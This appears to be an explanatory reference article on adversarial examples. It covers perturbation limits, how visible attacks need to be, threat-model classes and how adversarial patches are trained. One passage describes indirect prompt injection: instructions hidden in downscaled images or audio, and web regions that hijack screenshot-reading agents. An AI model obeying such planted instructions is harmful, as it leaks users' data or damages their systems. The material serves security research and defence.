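# How visible can an adversarial example be? Perturbation limits and disguise in image and audio attacks

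## What is an adversarial example, and what does a perturbation limit measure?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, but speech recognisers, spam filters and malware detectors are vulnerable too. The attacker's changes can range from invisible to obvious. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to see, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, placed a printed sticker in full view beside a banana, and the classifier's label changed from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%.

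Both count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, which depends only on the attacker's purpose, not on how the input looks to a person. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines them as inputs that someone has intentionally built to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the same wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because, in their view, the important fact about such an input is that an adversary supplied it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had a practical reason to agree in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because they wanted to make adversarial examples that mislead people. A picture that changes a person's answer has necessarily changed what the person perceives, so a definition that required imperceptibility would have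 ruled out their experiment.

Many writers nevertheless use the term more narrowly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires the input to resemble a valid one to humans. NIST, the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample and often imperceptible (2025), and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a natural-looking input with a small perturbation. In a footnote to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) remark that hidden voice commands (noises that a speech recogniser transcribes as commands but that people do not recognise as speech) are strictly speaking not adversarial examples, because they resemble no original recording. The broad definition is more useful for studying how visible an attack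 can be, because the narrow one already restricts visibility.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack is targeted if it must cause one particular error, and untargeted if any error will do. Given a picture of a cat, a targeted attacker might need the classifier to answer "dog", while an untargeted attacker accepts any answer except "cat". The toaster sticker is a targeted attack. In some settings, only one kind of error is useful to an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and that there may be nobody who wants a harmless program classified as malware.

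Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which in NIST's definition includes the training data, the architecture and the settings that govern training. Few real attackers know that much, but testers assume it to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the learned parameters.

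An attacker with only black-box access to a model can train a substitute on that model's answers, build adversarial examples against the substitute, and then submit them to the real model. According to OpenAI, the real model will very often misclassify them too.

### The standard problem

Write x for the original image as a list of numbers, y for its correct label, and δ for the perturbation, meaning the difference between the attacked image and the original. The loss L(x + δ, y) is a number that rises as the model's answer moves away from y. The standard problem is then to

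choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖p measures the perturbation's size, and the perturbation limit ε is the largest size the rules permit. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences. In those papers, x comes from a dataset and the attacker cannot choose it. In the targeted version, the attacker minimises the loss for the label they want instead of maximising the loss for the correct one.

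A white-box attacker uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each value in the image would affect the loss. The quickest method is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), moving every value up or down by the full ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step would leave it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it as their standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests, but does not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

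A perturbation limit exists first of all to keep the label y correct. Without one, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, states the condition that the limit approximates. If g gives the true label and f the model's answer, an attacked input x′ is adversarial when g(x′) = g(x) while f(x′) ≠ g(x). No program can compute g, or f would be unnecessary, so researchers limit a distance that a program can compute and assume that any input within the limit keeps its label.

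A perturbation can be noticeable without changing an image's correct label. For their experiment on people, Elsayed and colleagues chose a limit of 32 on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. They wanted a perturbation that viewers could notice on the screen but that would not change what someone with unlimited time would see in the picture.

### Three measures of size

The common measures of perturbation size are Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner define as ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with the sum running over every value in the image. Three of these norms account for nearly all uses.

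- L0 counts the values that have changed at all: the number of i for which δᵢ ≠ 0. (It is a count by convention, since the formula breaks down at p = 0.)
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change: max |δᵢ|. An L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every value in the image, but none by more than ε.

Measures of perturbation size can disagree about which of two changes is larger. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each between 0 and 1. One attacker adds faint noise that changes every value by 8/255. Another changes only the 7,500 values in a 50×50 patch, by 0.5 each. The patch attack changes far fewer values, but its L2 size is larger, at about 43.3 (0.5 × √7,500) compared with about 12.2 (8/255 × √150,528) for the noise.

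| Measure | Noise over the whole image | 50×50 patch |
|---|---|---|
| L0, counting values | 150,528 (all) | 7,500 (about 5%) |
| L0, counting pixels | 50,176 (all) | 2,500 (about 5%) |
| L2 | about 12.2 | about 43.3 |
| L∞ | about 0.031 | 0.5 |

The patch is sixteen times larger than the noise by L∞ and three and a half times larger by L2, but only a twentieth of the size by L0. Whether a perturbation is small therefore depends on the measure. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows the noise but not the patch, while an L0 limit of 10,000 values allows the patch but not the noise. L2 doesn't measure how the change is spread across the picture. A patch that changed each of its values by about 0.14 would have the same L2 size as the noise, even though it would cover only a twentieth of the picture.

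*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) sets an L2 limit of 1 when training classifiers on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a limit of 40 when the aim is to produce visible changes. According to the paper, perturbations at the higher limit could change the image's true class. The patch in the example has an L2 size just above 40. The noise has an L2 size twelve times the training limit, even though 8/255 is a routine L∞ setting. Part of this gap arises because the paper also trains under an L∞ limit of 0.005, which is unusually strict for these photographs.

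Two papers can also report different figures for the same attack. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count each changed pixel once, however many of its three colour values changed, which gives the patch a size of 2,500. They report L2 and L∞ on a 0-to-1 scale, and both numbers would be 255 times as large on a 0-to-255 scale.

### Where the limit came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2, that made the network assign that label, with no preset limit on size. In one demonstration, they altered pictures until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that figure is a root-mean-square change per value, the measure they define elsewhere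 in the paper, it corresponds to an L2 size of about 2.5 on the 224×224 image above.

The researchers were studying what networks learn, and they were most surprised that the same altered images could also fool a network trained on different examples. They also compared their perturbations with random noise and found that the pattern of a change mattered far more than its size. When they added so much random noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that the digits were hardly readable, a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero.

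Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ shifts the sum by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. If every δᵢ has magnitude ε and the same sign as its weight, the shifts add up to εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. For 150,528 values and ε = 8/255, that is about 4,700m. If the signs are random instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the sum would typically change by about 12m. Both perturbations have the same L∞ size. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the signs, and it grows with the number of values in the image.

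The same paper instead fixed the limit, ε, in advance and tested how much damage an attacker could do within it. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so the paper argued that a classifier should not respond to them. For the panda image it set ε to 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which Elsayed and colleagues later noted is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store. On MNIST, however, it used 0.25, because each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without difficulty. So from the start ε was justified in two ways, by the precision of the data and by whether people could still recognise the correct label, and the second permits changes that anyone can see.

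Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later wrote that the norm limit in the 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Others treated the limit, with varying degrees of caution, as a model of human perception. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, adopted the L∞ limit as a natural choice, and left fuller notions of similarity to future work. Lp norms match human perception only loosely, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but a large one under any Lp norm.

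Carlini and colleagues concede that the toy problem matches real threats poorly, but argue that it is still useful because a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Passing the test is therefore necessary for security but does not prove it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the same view and describe the problem as still largely unsolved. The usual limit is 8/255, though it varies with the material. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls that value common for natural-image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but uses 4/255 for most of its own tests.

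### What a person notices

No norm determines whether people will notice an attack, so researchers also need terms for how people respond to one. They often use these terms interchangeably, but four are worth distinguishing.

An attacked input is indistinguishable from its original if a person comparing the two cannot tell which is which. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step out of 255. The original and altered pictures look the same side by side.

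A perturbation is imperceptible if a person cannot see or hear it in the attacked input under stated conditions. This standard is easier for an attacker to meet than one that lets the person compare the input with the original, and whether a perturbation meets it can depend heavily on the conditions. Elsayed and colleagues explain that the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze. A fine-grained change at the edge of a picture can therefore be undetectable to a viewer who keeps looking at the middle, though the same viewer might notice it immediately by looking straight at it.

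A change is content-preserving if the subject or message survives, however obvious the change is. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or put a wide border round it. Viewers notice the change but don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

An input is non-suspicious if a person takes it for an ordinary one, even if they notice unusual features in it. The same paper describes a group of people who are banned from a building and want to get one member past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance. Any disguise will do as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. The guards don't know every banned person's face and never see this person undisguised, so they can't compare the disguised face with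 the original. A limit on the distance between the two would therefore restrict nothing that the guards could notice.

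## When does an attacker need to hide the change?

Whether an attacker has to hide a change depends on who will see or hear the input and what that person can do about it. Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers using situations such as a guarded entrance. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that nobody could detect and found no convincing case, though some later attacks come closer.

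### Five kinds of freedom

The classification concerns what an attacker may submit to the model. It has five classes, from the most restricted attacker to the least.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from an input that they did not choose, and must keep the result indistinguishable from it.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again starts from a given input, but only its content has to survive, such as the identity of the person in a picture.
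- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker can submit anything that carries a certain kind of content. If the content is a cat, any cat will do. The content may also be a function that a program has to perform, in which case human perception may not matter at all.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker can submit anything.

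Gilmer and colleagues preferred "indistinguishable" to "imperceptible" because the word stresses the comparison with the starting input. They also allowed for degrees of indistinguishability, since some attacks benefit when the altered input is harder to tell apart from the original but don't depend entirely on this.

Having to carry out an attack in the physical world limits the attacker, but this is separate from having to hide the change. For example, someone who wears a mask is limited by what masks can do, but the mask doesn't have to look like the face underneath.

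### Who perceives the input

The table applies three questions to the main scenarios in the paper. Gilmer and colleagues state some of the answers directly, and the rest follow from how each scenario works.

| Scenario | Class | Who perceives the input? | Is the original at hand? | What happens on discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated pay-per-view stream | Content-preserving | Viewers, who are accomplices | No | Nothing, unless the rights holder finds out |
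| Harassing image on social media | Content-preserving | Other users, who are bystanders | Usually not | Users report it and the site may ban the uploader |
| Banned person at an entrance | Non-suspicious | Guards, who work for the defender | No | The guards stop the person |
| Spam | Content-constrained | The recipient, who is the target | There is none | The recipient deletes the message |
| Malware | Content-constrained | Usually nobody | There is none | Analysts study the program |
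| Stolen phone with face unlock | Unconstrained | Only the thief | No | Nobody is there to discover it |

Pirates have the least need to hide the change, because their viewers want the attack to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues note that such attacks already happen and that some pirates simply film a television screen.

Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a person must get it past an automatic filter while keeping the victim clearly recognizable to other users. Those users are neither helping the attacker nor guarding the site. They may notice an odd border or a strange background, but they are more likely to report the picture for its content, which the harasser cannot hide without defeating the purpose. The site's response may matter more, since the harasser has few chances to experiment if the site bans uploaders after their first failed attempt.

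Only the guards constrain the attacker at the entrance. If nobody watches the cameras, the same attacker can submit any input, and the scenario moves from the non-suspicious class to the unconstrained one. A voice-assistant command hidden in a television advertisement moves between the same two classes, depending on whether anyone is listening.

Spammers and malware authors have no original that their work must resemble. Spammers sometimes put their message in an image they compose from scratch to evade the filter. Malware authors write viruses that encrypt their harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it, so copies of one virus can look very different to a detector. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen malicious program and make only a few small edits, although two of the defence papers they reviewed assume roughly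 that.

In phishing, the person looking at the input is the victim and has a reason to look for signs of fraud. A fake login page has to get past an automatic detector and then persuade someone to type in a password. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested the second step on 470 people. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them genuine. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

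Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 85% of those with added typing errors. They recognised 50% to 56% of the pages with a new background image, a row of extra images at the bottom or a visible password, and none of these three rates differed significantly from the rate for ordinary pages. A new background changes far more of the screen than a misspelt word does, yet only 3 of the 89 comments the researchers analysed on those pages mentioned it. Participants knew the study was about phishing, so people would probably catch fewer pages in everyday life.

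Participants who said they sometimes or often visited a brand's site were more likely to misjudge a page in that brand's name than those who rarely or never did. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains this. A phisher therefore has to avoid the particular changes that people associate with fraud, which is different from keeping the overall change small.

### Easier ways to attack

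Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios researchers most often used to justify small perturbations. For each, they asked whether someone with the stated goal would choose a subtle change.

The most common scenario was a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise, and the sign may fail against the system in a real car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always removes it from the camera's view, in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on the paper, also suggests dangling a fake tree branch in front of it. Signs blow over in the wind too, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs even without an attacker.

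The comparison leaves out that an altered sign could mislead cars for much longer than a fallen one. Every driver can see that a sign has fallen, and someone may soon put it back up, but the altered sign looks normal. The example shows that an attacker can do without subtlety, though subtlety may still be useful.

The other scenarios include a human check. Researchers have suggested altering a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written. A teller who compares the cheque's image with the transaction will see the discrepancy, and the bank will reverse the payment. Researchers have also shown that patterned glasses could make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. If a guard compares the wearer with the photograph the system returns, the glasses will not fool the guard, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool both the guard and the system.

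Together, these examples make it hard to defend the claim that attackers need indistinguishable changes. A change that misleads only the machine may achieve little if a person checks the result, and the attacker can use a cruder change if nobody does.

Number plates are a harder case because the people who might notice the change are not the ones who check the result. A driver who alters a plate to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a misreading, since a person may review the photograph and anyone wrongly ticketed can contest it. Gilmer and colleagues expected such a driver to prefer a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud. But they accepted that the driver had some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case police stopped the car for something else.

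A driver in Florida could go to jail over a sticker that defeats police cameras, according to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025). Other people do not try to hide their changes. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, describes the conspicuous patterns that Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, designs for clothing and car wraps to hinder some surveillance software. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports on a whole car decorated for the same purpose. Anyone on the street can see the pattern, but that does not help the camera read the car correctly.

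### An attack that changes nothing

An attacker may not need a perturbation at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, so there is no change for a person to notice. (A test set is the examples that researchers hold back from training to measure a model's accuracy.) Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because every defended model still made some mistakes on ordinary images. Many of the defences made the model less accurate on these images, which gave the attacker more mistakes to find.

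People with no special training can fool an image classifier. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some had dressed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, but others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone.

The attack becomes much stronger if the attacker can reuse a mistake. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked through the numbers. If a classifier gets a share r of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find the first mistake. With m attempts in all, and the same mistake repeated from then on, the error rate under attack is approximately

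(m − 1/r) / m.

If a classifier gets 2% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, an attacker with 10,000 attempts needs about 50 to find an image it misclassifies. The attacker can then submit that image for the remaining 9,950 attempts, which all succeed, so the error rate is 99.51% with the first mistake included. Keeping the error rate down to 5% would require a classifier that makes only about one mistake in 10,000 on ordinary images. Training against small perturbations doesn't help, because it generally does not reduce errors on unaltered images and often increases them.

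How useful it is to search for a model's mistakes depends on what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails. Goodfellow imagines an intruder trying on different pairs of patterned glasses at a guarded entrance. Each failure may lead to arrest, so the intruder can't search for mistakes there. But if the system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and search in private. Searching is even easier for someone who wants to get a fake political image past a detector, because they can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and many different images would do the damage they want.

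### How to count errors

Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper but disagreed with part of its argument in a separate subsection. His co-authors held that a model that makes mistakes across a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that volume is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image from each original, each a single point with no volume, yet most undefended models get those images wrong and an attacker can find them immediately. He thought it mattered more whether errors are easy to find, shared by different models and repeatable by an attacker.

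He also objected to treating every loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, a defence is worthwhile when

p × (errors prevented under attack) > (1 − p) × (errors added on ordinary inputs),

with both quantities measured as rates. In an example from his earlier work with two colleagues, one defence was better than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice at any level of attack.

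This disagreement concerns the value of defences against small perturbations and gives no reason to think that attackers need to make their changes invisible. Goodfellow separately argued that small perturbations are worth studying because they can reveal how neural networks work, and that such basic research may later help security. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests less flatteringly that the topic is popular because one short equation defines the problem and researchers don't need expertise in a particular application to work on it.

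### What real attackers have done

Records of actual attacks mostly support the view that attackers prefer crude methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest the researchers found tricks phishers had known for decades.

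Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers conclude that an attacker will choose the approach that requires the fewest resources, counting skill and time as well as computing power.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. It repeatedly found attacks that would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and attacks that academics had carried out without malice. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still finds gradient attacks impractical, because outsiders can neither inspect nor freely query a deployed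 intrusion detector.

This evidence is biased toward attacks that were noticed, so it supports the claim that crude attacks are common more strongly than the claim that subtle ones are absent. A hidden attack that works may never reach an incident database. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

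### When hiding helps

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that an attacker who leaves little trace can more easily deny having done anything, and may be able to use the attack for longer before someone detects it. But they argued that an attacker who cannot make an indistinguishable change may still succeed with a more visible one, or by starting from another input.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answered them a few months later in *AdVersarial* with a case in which the attacker has fewer alternatives. Some ad-blockers use image classifiers to recognise advertisements. An advertising network that wants to evade one has a particular advertisement to show, so it can't use the test set attack and keep trying others until one gets through. It can inspect the classifier in full because the ad-blocker runs on the user's own computer. It also doesn't want to spoil the page for potential customers.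 Tramèr and colleagues called this a "perfect example" of the standard rules.

Altered advertisements, logos and page content misled seven ad-blocking classifiers. Every attempt to evade three classifiers that examined sections of a page succeeded within an L∞ limit of 2/255 or 4/255. To evade another that examined the whole page, a publisher could cover the page with a single mask that was 99% transparent and reuse it on other pages.

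The case is convincing about the starting point but less convincing about indistinguishability. Readers of the page never see the unaltered advertisement, so they can't compare the two versions. A visible change that looked like part of the design might bother them no more than an invisible one. The advertiser needs a change that doesn't annoy readers or obscure the message, and a very small perturbation is one safe way to achieve that.

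AI assistants have since given attackers another reason to hide the change, because the user is the person most likely to stop the attack. An attacker can plant instructions in images, recordings or web pages, which users then unknowingly pass to their assistants. This technique is known as indirect prompt injection.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but display written instructions when shrunk. Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. The security firm used such images to extract users' data from several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. SecurityWeek points out that in some cases, particularly with command-line tools, the user never sees the smaller version. The instructions can therefore be legible to the model as long as the full-size picture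 arouses no suspicion. The change to the full-size picture doesn't have to be imperceptible, because the user has no clean copy to compare it with.

The need for stealth in audio attacks also depends on who is listening. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in recordings because a user would be present during the attack. Someone trying to talk a model out of its safety rules is the user, and so has little need for stealth.

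An attacker may again have no need to hide the change if software views the image instead of a person. *AgentHijack* (2026) studies AI agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. The attacker controls one visible region of a web page that the agent may visit while doing a harmless task for its user. The attack counts as successful only if it causes real damage in the test environment, such as changing a configuration file or stopping a service. *MIP against Agent* (2025) likewise places malicious image patches in desktop and social-media screenshots. The user may never see the patch unless they are watching the screen while the agent works.

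### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how the audience affects the best size of change. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a larger change is more likely to fool the machine but also more likely to attract notice, that these two chances are independent, and that notice always defeats the attack. Then

value = chance of success × (1 − chance of being noticed).

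Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.20 if the change is small, 0.60 if it is medium and 0.95 if it is large. A casual observer notices these changes with probability 0.02, 0.30 and 0.90 respectively. A reviewer who has the original notices them with probability 0.05, 0.80 and 1.00.

| Change | Nobody watching | Casual observer | Reviewer with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196 | 0.20 × 0.95 = **0.19** |
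| Medium | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.70 = **0.42** | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| Large | **0.95** | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 0.95 × 0 = 0 |

A large change works best for an attacker when nobody is watching, a medium change when there is a casual observer, and a small change when a reviewer has the original. A thief with a stolen phone is in the first situation, and a disguised visitor is roughly in the second. None of Gilmer and colleagues' main scenarios includes a reviewer who has the original.

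An attack often still works after people notice the change. Viewers of a pirated stream, for example, notice the border and keep watching. If noticing the change defeats the attack only a fraction d of the time, the attack's value becomes success × (1 − d × notice). With the casual observer, the large change is the best choice whenever d is below about 0.52.

Discovery can also harm the attacker beyond the failure of one attempt. Suppose the attacker loses c times as much from being caught as they gain from a success, so we subtract c × notice from the value. With the casual observer, the small change is then worth more than the medium one if c exceeds 0.8. An intruder who faces arrest might therefore choose a subtler disguise than a spammer would, even if both faced equally observant people.

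The independence assumption can also fail. A guard may look closely only at people the machine has flagged. The guard then mostly notices attempts that have already failed, so a large change helps the attacker more than the table suggests.

Finally, some attackers want to use the same change repeatedly. If each use carries the same risk and the first notice ends the attack, the expected number of successes is

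success × (1 − notice) / notice.

With the casual observer, that gives 9.8 successes for the small change, 1.4 for the medium one and about 0.1 for the large one. An attacker who needs only one success should still choose the medium change, but one who wants the attack to keep working should choose the small one.

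## How does a visible adversarial patch work, and why is it not hidden?

An adversarial patch is a perturbation that changes only one region of an image or scene but can change that region as much as the attacker likes. Most patches are easy to see. Brown and colleagues, who made the toaster sticker, argued that an attacker might accept this because many systems act on a model's output without a person checking each input, and because someone who does see a strange sticker may take it for art. An attacker who does not try to hide the perturbation can make one that works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

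### Training a patch

In the standard attack, the attacker starts from one image and searches for a perturbation that fits it. Brown and colleagues searched instead for a single patch that would work on any image. They defined an operator A(p, x, l, t), which takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator transforms the patch and then pastes it over the image at that location, replacing whatever was underneath. Training looks for the patch p that maximises

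E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, such as "toaster", and E is the average over training images and random locations and transformations. Each round of training pastes the current patch into random images at random positions, angles and sizes, then adjusts its colours to raise the classifier's score for "toaster". Because the background and angle keep changing, a pattern that depends on a particular background or angle scores badly.

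This averaging is called expectation over transformation. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles, including a 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle. An attacker can't predict exactly how a printed object will appear on camera, but can train against a wide range of rotations, sizes, brightness levels and noise, so that the real view only has to fall within that range.

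The logarithm in the formula also favours patches that work in every view. In an invented example, one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 in three views out of four and 0.01 in the fourth, while another gives it 0.60 in all four. The first patch has the higher average probability (0.745 compared with 0.60) but the lower average logarithm (about −1.16 compared with −0.51). The second patch therefore scores better in training, because it produces the wrong label in every view, though with less confidence.

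Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet classifiers. They trained some patches against all five together and others against a single model. For a black-box test, they trained a patch against four models and tried it on the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 images, placing the patch at random in each one. The patches succeeded more often when they covered more of the image. An ordinary photograph of a toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less successful, so the patch's effect did not come only from adding a toaster to the picture.

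A patch that works on any image has to be larger than a perturbation made for one image. The paper contrasts its results with an attack that changes a single pixel of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture, about 0.1% of the image, and still fools a classifier on most pictures. That attack uses a new pixel for each picture and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while the toaster patch has to produce one particular label wherever it is placed.

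VGG16, the model that classified the banana as a toaster with 99% confidence, was one of the five models used to train the patch. The demonstration was therefore a white-box attack, which is easier than attacking a model not used in training. The researchers also tried the printed patch on Demitasse, a phone app they had not trained against. It sometimes worked, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They advised anyone printing the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

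They attribute the attack's success to the classification task. A photograph may contain several things, but an ImageNet classifier has to return one label, so it learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch is more salient to the network than any real object. If this is right, the patch can work while the banana stays unaltered and in full view.

### Area and place become the limit

A patch attack still has a limit, but the limit no longer applies to the strength of the change at each pixel. Let M be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The attacked image is then

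x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies the images value by value. The patch p can take any colour, so the L∞ size of the perturbation can reach its maximum of 1. The rules restrict how many pixels M may cover and often where they may lie. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) calls the first restriction an area budget. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) likewise confines its patch to a region and leaves the content otherwise free, although it then uses that freedom to make the patch look natural.

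A patch can have a large effect even if it covers a small area. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, faint noise that changes every value in a 224×224 image by 8/255 shifts the output by about 4,700m, where m is the average size of the weights. A 50×50 patch that changes each of its 7,500 values by 0.5 shifts the output by 3,750m, assuming weights of similar size. The patch covers 5% of the image but has about four-fifths of the noise's effect. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide.

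*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) explicitly limited where a patch could go. Its patches covered about 2% of the pixels and none of the main object, yet they fooled Inception v3 at very high rates and could be moved to other images and locations. On a 224×224 image, 2% is a square about 32 pixels wide. Keeping the patch off the main object ensures that the correct label stays correct, as ε does in the standard problem. If a patch covered a cat's face, people might not recognize the cat either, and the classifier's mistake would prove little.

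A sticker's share of the picture falls with the square of its distance from the camera. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture from one metre away covers about 1.25% from two metres and 0.2% from five. An attacker who can't control the distance therefore needs a bigger sticker, which is easier for people to see.

### What visibility buys

Anyone who can reach a scene can put a patch in it as a sticker, without editing the image file, whereas adding faint noise to a whole photograph requires altering it after it is taken or controlling everything in front of the lens. The patch's designer also doesn't need to know what else will be in view, so one person can design a patch and post it online for others to print.

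A strong pattern also holds up better than a faint one when it is printed and then seen by a camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe what an attack on a road sign has to withstand. The distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light may change too. The background also varies, and the attacker can't add the pattern to it. Printers reproduce some colours badly. The camera also has to be able to register the perturbation, which limits how faint it can be. That limit depends on the camera, not the human eye, so a perturbation could in principle be strong enough for the camera to register but too faint for a person to see.

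An attacker with access to the camera can also reach many scenes at once. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera instead of the target object and is inconspicuous to someone viewing the camera's picture. The paper criticizes earlier physical attacks for requiring someone to modify every object of interest and for making changes that anyone inspecting those objects could see.

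### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known physical experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They used a mask to confine the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign and averaged over many views, as in expectation over transformation. These views included computer-generated variations and also real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

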